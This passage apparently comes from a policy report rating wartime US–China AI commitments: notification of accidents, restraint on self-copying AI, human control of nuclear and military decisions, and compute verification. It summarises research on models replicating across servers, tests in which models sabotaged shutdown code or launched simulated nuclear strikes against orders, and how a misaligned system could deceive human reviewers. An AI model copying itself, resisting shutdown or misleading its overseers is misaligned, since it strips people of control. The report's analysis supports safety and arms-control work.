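Visibility of a breach is the hardest rating to improve. A government that hid an accident could claim it had never noticed, and OpenAI's 54 days in the Medicare case would make this believable. So the threat of retaliation would do little to enforce a duty to warn. A government would mostly send a warning when it expected to benefit.

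A general duty to notify the other side of AI accidents therefore rates poor in a limited war. A narrower duty rates fair if it covers only accidents in which an AI system crosses a limit that both sides want to keep, or also threatens the state sending the notice. In a general war, both duties rate poor.

Two peacetime measures would improve the odds of notification in a limited war. One is a legal deadline for AI companies to report serious accidents to their own government. The other is an equivalent rule for military units, with someone on duty who knows about the secret systems. A war would not end either measure, because neither needs the enemy's agreement, and both address the steps that took longest in 2026.

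## Restraint on releasing AI systems that copy themselves

Under this commitment, no state would deliberately release an AI system that can copy itself to new computers and keep operating without human direction. Each state would restrain only its own weapons, so enemies would not need to communicate. Unlike a hotline, the commitment directly addresses one route to loss of control. Whether it would last depends mostly on whether commanders think such a system would hurt the enemy more than their own side.

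### What the rule covers

The word "deliberately" excludes accidents, which fall under the duty to warn, and "without human direction" excludes a cyber agent whose operators choose each new target.

"Copy" is hard to define. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts only a complete working replica, meaning the model's weights, its application code and the software needed to run it. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for this ability, adds that the copy must persist and work in different computing environments. Both definitions are too narrow for a rule of war. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and rely on a language model for their thinking, so they can spread by copying those files without moving any weights. A large model could also install a smaller model, which isn't strictly a copy of itself, on every machine it enters. A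 workable rule would cover any system that keeps setting up new working AI systems after its operators have stopped directing it, regardless of which files move.

The rule does not cover ordinary malware. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, can do enormous damage, but it follows instructions that its programmers fixed in advance. The rule also does not cover autonomous weapons, since a drone that picks its own targets can't make more drones. Tying the rule to autonomous weapons in negotiations would be a mistake. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a UN conference in November 2026 agreed to two more years of talks on autonomous weapons but made no commitment to binding rules. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States, which are developing these weapons.

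A rule against self-copying also needs to stay separate from any rule against self-improvement. An AI system could make itself far more capable without leaving its data centre, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to want that. A rule that banned both would require a much larger sacrifice and be much harder to keep.

### The Beijing statement and later red lines

Scientists from both countries have already proposed a similar line. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers. After the Beijing meeting of March 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed a ban on AI systems that can copy or upgrade themselves without people's express approval and help. The ban would cover both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West,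 China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University also signed. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' own account, the scientists presented the proposal the next day to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic but are not reported to have promised anything.

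The Beijing line is stricter than a wartime restraint in one respect, because it forbids a system from being able to copy itself, even if nobody uses that ability. It is looser in another, because it allows copying with explicit human approval, and a general who orders a release has given that approval, at least for the first copy. The scientists were probably thinking of systems that escape rather than systems that armies launch, so a wartime rule would have to state that human approval does not make a release permissible.

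Later statements have not closed this gap. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes a follow-up meeting in Venice, where Hinton, Bengio, Yao and others discussed how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from that meeting, would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems won't cross red lines like those from Beijing. This requirement doesn't cover a military acting on its own government's orders.

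In September 2025 more than 200 politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the *Global call for AI red lines*, which asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. It mentioned autonomous replication only as a possible red line. A year later, more than 27 heads of state and government signed a call for AI to remain under human control, according to the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) by CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect. That statement's own first demand concerns self-improvement. The dialogues have also shifted to other dangers. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the fifth meeting focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state groups, and treated loss of control as one of the later challenges. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have adopted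 a red line on self-copying for its own armed forces.

### What current systems can do

The UK AI Security Institute splits the ability to self-replicate into four parts: obtaining resources, taking the model's weights, installing them on new computers, and persisting there for long periods. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks of this kind. The models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but they succeeded at many of the parts and were improving quickly. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that the Institute's measured success rate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. These were controlled tests, and a system that succeeds at most of the parts can still fail to replicate. *SOCK* found in 2025 that models had serious trouble persisting, partly because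 they lost track of what they had been doing.

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade then tested the whole sequence by instructing models to break into a server and set up a working AI system on it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. Both installed Qwen, a freely downloadable Chinese model, because they had no access to their own weights. A smaller Qwen model copied itself in 33 percent of its runs. In a separate trial, it spread from the first machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the initial instruction. The four machines were on three continents.

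The servers were easy targets. Each had one planted weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the models where to look. Each server also had a powerful graphics processor, which few machines on the internet have. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable, and that as far as he knew, nobody had done this outside a test.

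Smaller models would be less noticeable and could run on more machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026), two Anthropic researchers, estimate in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2 was the only freely available model Zhou and Freeman tested that completed every step. It reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials.

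The result is weaker than it sounds. GLM-5.2 did the copying, but it is far too large for such devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each one, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains. Gregory Kurtzer, a software executive quoted by Nolan, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. The forecast that small models will catch up by the end of 2026 also assumes that they keep improving at their past rate.

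A copier of this kind would spread slowly. If it started on one device and the number of copies doubled every three days, it would need about 60 days to reach a million devices, which is too slow for a week-long war but not for a year-long one.

The AI Security Institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. That is reassuring about accidents but much less so about deliberate release, because a military would order the system to copy itself. Air and colleagues note that further training can remove a downloadable model's refusals. A well-funded cyber unit could probably build a crude self-copying system today, though nobody has publicly shown one that could survive for long against competent defenders.

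### Reasons for a government to hold back

A self-copying system could easily spread to its owner's networks. The United States and China use much of the same hardware and software, and two Anthropic researchers got a small model to set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware. That adaptability would make the system useful against an enemy but hard to confine to the enemy's machines.

If testers missed a flaw in the system's goals, every copy would have it. Later copies might also behave differently from the one the military tested. In the Anthropic experiments, small models left notes for their successors, and the success rate at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones. These notes made the copies better at a task the researchers had chosen, but over many generations without supervision, similar notes could also pass on mistakes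 or a changed understanding of the orders.

Releasing a self-copying system would also put allies and neutral countries at risk. If an American system shut down Japanese ports, the United States could lose the bases it was fighting from. China would want its trading partners to stay out of the war, and they would be less likely to do so if a Chinese system attacked their hospitals or banks.

Commanders may worry most about being unable to recall a self-copying system, since governments usually want to be able to stop a war even while they are trying to win it. Copies on thousands of machines have no central off switch, so a government that agreed to a ceasefire could not make them stop. The enemy would see the attacks continue and might reasonably conclude that the offer had been a trick.

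If leaders accept these arguments, they will expect a breach to harm their own side, and the repeated-game condition holds even without monitoring. But the people who need convincing may have good reasons to doubt the arguments. Some criminal malware already skips computers in chosen countries, so a cyber commander could think the aiming problem can be solved. A leadership that expects to fall within weeks will also care much less about what the system does next year.

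### Poison gas in the Second World War

Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and Germany had large stocks of poison gas but almost never used it against each other in Europe. German forces reportedly used toxic smoke against Soviet soldiers sheltering in quarries in Crimea in 1942. Gas was used on a larger scale against people who could not retaliate with it. Germany murdered vast numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps. Japan used gas against Chinese troops, and Italy had used it in Ethiopia a few years earlier.

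Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation. President Franklin Roosevelt publicly promised in June 1943 that the United States would answer gas with gas. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but an adviser reportedly told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. A second explanation is that gas was of little use to the armies of the time. This fits Legro's point that no major service had organised itself around gas, as well as the German army's dependence on speed and on horses, which were hard to protect from gas.

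The political scientist Richard Price puts more weight on stigma, which set gas apart from weapons that killed just as cruelly. But stigma and law were not enough by themselves. In 1940, Britain planned to gas German troops on its beaches if they invaded. In July 1944, Winston Churchill asked his commanders to study using gas against Germany, and they advised against it mainly for practical reasons. Retaliation and low military value probably explain most of the restraint, while stigma helped by discouraging the preparations that would have made gas more useful.

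The First World War suggests that the risk of harming their own side may not stop militaries from using a weapon. At Loos in September 1915, British chlorine drifted back onto British troops, yet Britain and its enemies went on using gas until 1918. Commanders treated the wind as a technical problem. Cyber commanders might treat the spread of an AI system into their own networks the same way, but the danger would be greater because chlorine disperses within hours, while an AI system could keep coming back.

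The victim of an AI attack might lack the kind of physical evidence that let the Allies trace an accidental gas release to its source in December 1943. German bombers hit an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari, and the gas killed more than 80 Allied servicemen. Doctors did not know at first what they were treating, and a German gas attack was one possibility. Stewart Alexander, an American medical officer, traced the gas to the ship after a diver brought up fragments of an American bomb casing. Investigators of an AI attack might find only a model that anyone can download, which would not show who released it.

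### What NotPetya suggests

States have already released code that spreads by itself. On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence launched a worm called NotPetya against Ukraine, where Russia was backing an armed conflict in the east. The worm looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It spread to companies far from the fighting, disabling computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. It also hit Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia nearly eight months after the attack, and Russia denied responsibility. The known responses were sanctions and criminal charges against intelligence officers, not a comparable attack.

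Russia released the NotPetya worm in 2017, harming its own companies as well as others, and faced modest consequences. This is strong evidence that no effective norm against self-spreading code existed at the time. If uncontrolled worldwide spread did not seem unacceptable then, a rule against self-copying AI, which is more adaptable, has a weak foundation.

But NotPetya also gave governments a reason to want a norm of restraint. Microsoft reported in June 2022 that Russia had been careful during its full-scale invasion to keep destructive malware within particular Ukrainian networks. Russia may have learned from 2017 that spreading malware widely was wasteful, or it may have feared drawing NATO into the war. Either motive would support restraint on self-copying AI. Russia's restraint was only partial, though. On the first day of the invasion, its attack on a satellite network disrupted thousands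 of wind turbines in Germany. On balance, NotPetya shows that states can't yet count on each other to hold back, but it doesn't show that they would always gain by releasing such systems.

### What would tempt a state to release one

War could increase the military value of self-copying systems. If fighting cut cables and jammed satellites, a cyber unit might lose contact with agents it had planted in enemy networks. An agent that needed no instructions could keep working, and one that copied itself could survive the enemy's attempts to remove it. Air and colleagues write that one incentive for state-aligned groups to use such tools is to keep access to hacked infrastructure despite defenders' efforts. This incentive would be strongest for the side that was losing or had weaker communications.

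However, a cyber unit could get part of the benefit without breaking the rule. Before the war, it could plant agents that stay on particular machines and act on orders given in advance. These agents would be easier to remove than a system that copies itself, but easier to aim and test. A military that follows the rule therefore gives up only the extra advantage of copying, which would be smallest in a short war for which both sides had prepared.

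Attribution is a more serious weakness. If a self-copying AI system appeared in wartime, the victim would have to decide whether the enemy had released it, lost control of it or had nothing to do with it. Every model that completed the whole sequence in the Palisade tests by copying itself is free to download, and some run on hardware that rents for one or two dollars an hour. A criminal group or a third country could therefore start an outbreak that each side blamed on the other. In the repeated-game model, this makes punishment for a breach less likely and false accusations more likely, and both make restraint harder to sustain.

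A large state might also release a system against a smaller one that couldn't retaliate. Japan's use of gas in China and Russia's attack on Ukraine both fit this pattern. In a war over Taiwan, China might think it could release a system into Taiwanese networks without breaking a restraint it kept towards the United States. But Taiwanese and American networks are closely connected, so the system might soon spread to American ones.

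### A total ban compared with weaker lines

Two weaker rules would leave militaries more freedom. One would allow self-copying AI systems that have a reliable shutdown method. The other would allow self-copying systems but limit how far or where they may spread.

A total ban is the clearest of the three. "No self-copying AI" resembles "no gas", the kind of limit that Schelling expected enemies to arrive at without communicating. Officers can understand it, and a single confirmed release would clearly break it. But it also requires governments to give up the most, so a desperate government would be most tempted to break it.

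As a compromise, states could require a shutdown method, but an enemy could not see whether it existed and could exploit it if it did. In May 2017 the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered an internet address he had found in the code of WannaCry, a worm that was spreading around the world and that the United States attributes to North Korea. This happened to trigger a built-in switch, and the spread largely stopped. A military that remembered this would want to hide its own switch well or leave it out. The signal might also fail to reach copies on isolated networks. A misaligned system might ignore the signal, since Futurism mentions Palisade tests in which some models sabotaged the code meant to shut them down.

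Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is a discouraging precedent for limits on spread. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its designers limited how many machines each copy could infect by one of its routes and set a date on which it would stop spreading. Even so, according to the security company Symantec, it had reached about 100,000 computers by September 2010, roughly 40 percent of them outside Iran. A numerical limit also has no obvious value to settle on, and the victim could not tell whether an attacker had exceeded it deliberately or by mistake. A rule that allowed spread only on military networks would be clearer, but military supply depends on civilian ports and telephone companies.

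The ratings below apply to both kinds of war unless a cell gives a separate one for general war.

| Condition | Total ban | Shutdown method | Limits on spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without fresh cooperation | Good | Good | Good |
| Forgoes little military advantage | Fair; poor in general war | Fair; poor in general war | Good; fair in general war |
| Reveals few targets or secrets | Good | Good if kept private; poor if the enemy must be able to check it | Fair, since naming protected networks reveals something about the rest |
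| Breach is visible, and the injured side can respond | Fair: an outbreak is visible, but its source may not be; poor in general war | Poor | Poor |
| Doesn't look weak | Good | Good | Good |
| Equipment and staff survive | Good; fair in general war | Fair; poor in general war | Good; fair in general war |
| **Overall, limited war** | Fair, or good if both sides expect a release to harm them | Poor | Poor |
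| **Overall, general war** | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The total ban is more likely than the weaker rules to survive a limited war, even though it requires a larger sacrifice. Each side still has working networks, allies and an economy to protect, so the harm its own system could do to them remains a good reason not to release it. In a general war that reason may disappear. Bombing would leave fewer computers for a system to copy itself to, which would reduce the military gain from releasing one, but leaders who expected to lose everything might do so anyway.

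The weaker rules are still worth following even without an agreement with the enemy, because a cyber unit that tests its shutdown methods and confines its tools is less likely to break the ban by accident. The ban itself needs more preparation. Given Morrow's finding about early violations, both governments should announce it in peacetime and write it into their cyber units' orders. They should also have their own experts estimate how far a release would spread back into their networks, because commanders are more likely to believe that estimate than a warning from the other side.

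## Human control of nuclear weapons and major military decisions

Human control is a thin commitment because a government can keep people in charge of its own weapons without its enemy's cooperation, just as it can decline to release a self-copying system. It doesn't have to admit inspectors, share code or answer a hotline. Human control also limits what a misaligned AI system could do, because a system that can't fire a weapon on its own would first have to get past a person.

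The United States and China have discussed two such pledges. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2026, by the American account, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in all major military action. The nuclear pledge is much better documented and would be much easier to keep.

### The wording in 2024 and 2026

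Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's main account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same sentence with "stressed" instead of "affirmed".

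On military AI in general, the two presidents affirmed only a need for prudence and responsibility. This statement appears in the American text and in a longer Chinese one, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), but not in China's main account.

The nuclear sentence is clear, but it covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the warnings and assessments that reach a leader beforehand. American policy already went further. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision.

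Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. No written statement released after the talks included an agreement on military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The details come from Treasury Secretary Bessent's CNBC interview the next day. He described the understanding in three ways that differ a good deal in scope, all of which appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

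| Bessent's words ("SI" means AI) | What they would cover | What they would leave to AI |
|---|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every decision, down to a drone's choice of target | Nothing, though a person can be "involved" without being in charge |
| "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Large attacks, depending on what "major" means | Smaller attacks, even a great many of them |
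| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of an operation | Possibly everything after the start |

Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relies on the same interview, so it isn't independent confirmation. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, adds that Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". This is still only the American account, and it came one day after the remarks reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

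China's account is vaguer. Global Times (2026), drawing on the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi's call for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article attributes this call to Xi alone and doesn't mention military action. Xi had already used the phrase on his September visit to Washington, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

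The public evidence can't settle whether Bessent was describing a real private understanding or turning a familiar Chinese phrase into a specific promise. Both governments published nearly identical sentences in 2024, and again in September 2026 for the AI incident channel, so the lack of a matching Chinese sentence this time is a reason for doubt. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

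### Why leaders would keep the nuclear pledge

Few leaders want a general or a machine to be able to start a nuclear war. A president who handed the decision to software would give up the most important power of the office and might die if the software made a mistake. In the repeated-game model, the gain from a breach is therefore negative for most leaders most of the time, so the restraint holds even if the enemy can't check it.

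For the same reason, the pledge changes little at present. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He was more worried about the long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything about nuclear weapons or AI.

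Governments would be tempted to break the pledge if they feared that a first strike would kill their leaders before they could retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system, usually called Perimeter, to pass on a launch order in that case, though by most accounts it left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. Each of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carries a safe containing handwritten instructions from the prime minister for the same situation. Both countries relied on other people to act if their leaders were killed, and a government that wanted to keep the Lima pledge during a general war could do the same.

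At a conference in Seoul two months before Lima, China declined to sign a non-binding text calling for human control of nuclear use, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling* (2024) reported. When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan would not speak for Beijing. The Seoul text also covered many other military uses of AI, and, according to Tong Zhao, China prefers bilateral channels for serious business. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that China wanted to automate its nuclear forces, but it suggests that China was wary of making public commitments.

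### What the wider pledge would cost in battle

A pledge on all major military action conflicts with what both armed forces are trying to build, so its outlook is poor by Legro's test. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. In September, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment as AI enters warfare, but Congress has not passed either.

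Human control slows a military's response, which is easiest to see at sea. A supersonic missile flying just above the waves may hit a ship less than a minute after crossing the horizon, so a crew that had to approve each defensive shot could lose the ship. With drones, human control also depends on radio links. If the enemy jams them, the operator can either let the drones choose targets by themselves or lose the use of them.

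A narrow reading of "major" could exempt both cases, but it might also exempt nearly everything else. Presidents and their senior commanders already decide whether to invade an island or bomb a mainland port, and they are unlikely to leave those decisions to software. A pledge covering only such decisions would therefore be easy to keep but would change almost nothing. A broader pledge would matter much more, though it would probably fail in the first week of a war. "Major" also lacks the natural stopping point that Schelling thought enemies need. Ten thousand small drone strikes in a day could do more damage than one large raid, even if no single strike counted as major.

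### When approval stops being control

A person who must approve every attack before it happens has formal control, but not necessarily effective control. For effective control, the person also needs enough time to decide, some information that doesn't come from the machine, and the freedom to refuse without ruining their career.

On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had only minutes to judge the warning, and he correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and ground radar didn't confirm the launch. In March 2003, by contrast, an American Patriot air-defence system near the Kuwaiti border misidentified a returning British jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the system's classification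 and fired, killing both airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

Officers using AI in a war over Taiwan would often be closer to the Patriot crew's position than to Petrov's. An officer who has to review 60 proposed targets an hour has one minute for each. If the system is usually right, an officer who overrules it will usually be wrong, and the delay may get people killed, so approving everything starts to look like good judgement. Liao supports the Trump–Xi understanding partly because he expects commanders under pressure to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits reserve some decisions for people. But reserving a decision for an officer doesn't help much if the officer can't check what the machine proposes.

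Human review would be even less reliable if the AI were misaligned. Suppose officers catch half of a system's ordinary errors, so that 50 of every 100 bad recommendations get through. A system trying to mislead them could mainly make the kinds of bad recommendations they rarely catch, and nearly all 100 might get through. Exercises that measure how well officers spot ordinary errors would therefore overstate how well their review protects against a misaligned system.

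The same gap could open in nuclear decisions, even if both countries fully kept the Lima pledge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American strategy to connect the networks that commanders use on land, at sea, in the air and in space. AI is central to the part that organises incoming information and speeds up decisions, and the strategy also aims to bring nuclear command and communications into the same structure. This doesn't mean that AI filters nuclear warnings today, but a president could one day keep sole authority to order a launch while relying on software's account of the attack.

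Some experiments suggest what such software might recommend. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not solve the problem. These were role-plays with models that are now well out of date, and a model may behave differently in a real command post than in a text game. The results are a good reason to have a person who can overrule the software, but they don't show how often that person would need to.

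### What a misaligned system could still do

A pledge between governments has no direct effect on an AI system pursuing its own goal, but it gives governments a reason to keep the actual barrier, which is equipment that won't fire without a person's codes or hand on a switch. This equipment prevents the AI from commanding weapons directly only if the authorising step stays on hardware that the AI can't reach. If launch orders travel over a network that the AI can write to, it might forge one, and the missile crew would believe that a human had sent it.

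**An AI system could still deceive the people in charge.** If it prepares intelligence summaries, it could leave out the evidence against an attack or report an enemy mobilisation that isn't happening. A leader who then gave the order would be obeying the pledge. A second source of information that shares no software with the first, like Petrov's radar, would protect against this better than requiring another signature on the order.

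A pledge about military decisions would not cover much of the harm a misaligned system could do, because that harm would not involve weapons. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without any military authority. A more capable system could attack power grids, hospitals or banks through civilian networks.

A system could also escape during development, before any armed force had deployed it. Rules about who approves a strike apply only after deployment, and by then a developer may already have missed a flaw or lost a copy of the system. Self-replicating military agents would come under the separate ban on releasing them.

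Human control therefore blocks the most direct way a misaligned AI could cause mass killing, but probably not the most likely way. It would matter more if war led governments to connect AI more closely to their weapons.

### Whether a pledge that nobody can check is worth having

Sceptics can point to past arms control. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nothing comparable exists for AI. An inspector could watch an officer press a button and still not know whether the system would have fired anyway, and engineers could remove the button's function with a software update the same day.

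An unverifiable pledge may do harm. Each side could take an unusually fast enemy response as proof of cheating, which would give its generals an argument for cheating too. Politicians might also treat the matter as settled and stop working on better safeguards.

In favour of the commitment, Sullivan argued in the White House transcript that two rivals have to begin with a basic principle and build from there. He admitted he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would keep to the commitment. It also has a domestic benefit, because an admiral who wanted automatic retaliation would have to ask the president to break a public promise. Finally, it may help each side expect restraint from the other, as Morrow argues treaties do.

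The sceptics' argument is much stronger against the wider pledge than against the nuclear one. Leaders have their own reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons, so it matters little that nobody can verify compliance. In ordinary combat, each side could gain by cheating and would be unlikely to get caught, and the repeated-game model predicts that a pledge will collapse under those conditions.

A narrower version of the wider pledge might be more likely to survive a war. Liao told VOA that governments still lack concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war, and he wants them to develop these before a disaster. Governments could then use the scenarios to replace "major" with a short list, such as strikes on the other country's mainland, its nuclear forces or its missile-warning satellites. The mainland's coastline is the kind of conspicuous limit that Schelling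 had in mind. Commanders also usually plan attacks like these hours or days ahead, so waiting for a person's approval would cause little delay.

### How the two pledges rate

The ratings for the wider pledge assume that it covers attacks within a campaign as well as the order to begin one.

| Condition | Nuclear, limited war | Nuclear, general war | Wider, limited war | Wider, general war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
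| Works without fresh cooperation | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Forgoes little military advantage | Good | Fair: leaders may fear a first strike that kills them | Poor: slower decisions | Poor |
| Reveals few targets or secrets | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Breach is visible, and the injured side can respond | Poor, but a breach mainly endangers the side that commits it | Poor | Poor | Poor |
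| Doesn't look weak | Good | Good | Good: nobody sees it kept | Good |
| Equipment and staff survive | Good | Fair if leaders have named deputies | Fair: jamming cuts off operators | Poor |
| **Overall** | **Good** | **Fair** | **Poor** | **Poor** |

The nuclear pledge has the best rating of any commitment so far because its poor result on visibility is covered by the exception for breaches that hurt the side that commits them. Its rating drops in a general war mainly because leaders might come to see automatic retaliation as their only protection.

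The wider pledge fails on military advantage in both kinds of war. A pledge limited to the short list of strategic targets would rate fair in a limited war, because both governments would still want to keep the fighting away from those targets. In a general war, even this narrower pledge would rate poor, because they would already be attacking those targets, perhaps faster than people could approve each strike.

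## Compute verification, joint evaluations and shared research

Compute verification, joint evaluations and shared research all require a government to reveal a great deal to its enemy, unlike a commitment to keep people in charge of its weapons, which it can honour without revealing anything. They also deal most directly with the data centres and laboratories where misaligned AI would arise, so it matters whether any useful part of them could survive a war.

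### How compute verification works in peacetime

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a state can learn a good deal about what its rival is building from where the rival's chips are and what they are being used for. Governments can get this information by exchanging declarations of their data centres, allowing inspections, using chips that transmit it automatically, or monitoring data centres from outside.

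The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects misaligned superintelligence to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles that the United States and China would lead. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist yet.

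The MIRI draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval.

**Declarations** come first. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared facility. Each state submits a register of these clusters within 120 days and updates it at least every 90 days. The register lists each cluster's location, the number and type of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

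**On-site inspection** checks the declarations. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the facility and approve a monitored training run in writing before it starts. Cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work help show what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible today, though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a site's fences and gates as highly feasible, because existing security equipment would probably be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches a more intrusive method, in which tamper-evident taps record random samples of the data entering and leaving each chip. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no significant amount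 of data bypassed the taps.

**Chip-based reporting** would reduce the need for visits. One proposed method checks a chip's location by timing its replies to another computer. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through fibre-optic cable in a millisecond, so if the request and reply take one millisecond there and back, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. Scher and colleagues don't think current chips could withstand tampering by a state, and they estimate that secure versions are two to five years away.

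**Observation from outside** uses satellites and intelligence agencies. It is the only one of these methods that doesn't need the other side's consent.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, assesses only whether the methods are technically feasible and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which a war would make much worse.

### A declared data centre is also a target

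On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Amazon said in a statement carried by Fortune (2026) that the strikes had damaged buildings and disrupted their power supply. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes significant disruption to financial and other digital services in the region.

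According to an analysis republished by Georgia Tech, Iran's drone strikes were the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime, though it is less clear that Iran meant to hit the one in Bahrain. American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran the same month, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. So there was no sign of a tacit norm protecting data centres.

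Iran found the data centres it attacked without a treaty that declared their locations. As Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, data centres have addresses. Declaring a very large site therefore reveals little. A full register reveals much more, because it includes small clusters that an enemy might never have found and shows which sites hold the most valuable chips. Inspectors would learn more still. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that inspectors could gather details of a data centre's hardware, weaknesses and security systems. An inspector who had seen which substation supplied the building could tell an air force how to shut it down without hitting the building.

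The MIRI draft would increase this exposure by moving chips into fewer facilities, partly because Scher and colleagues want them to be easier to disable if a state breaks the rules. This makes sense as a deterrent in peacetime, but on the first day of a war each side would have a list of nearly all the enemy's AI chips. If both sides had complied, the list would be at most 90 days old.

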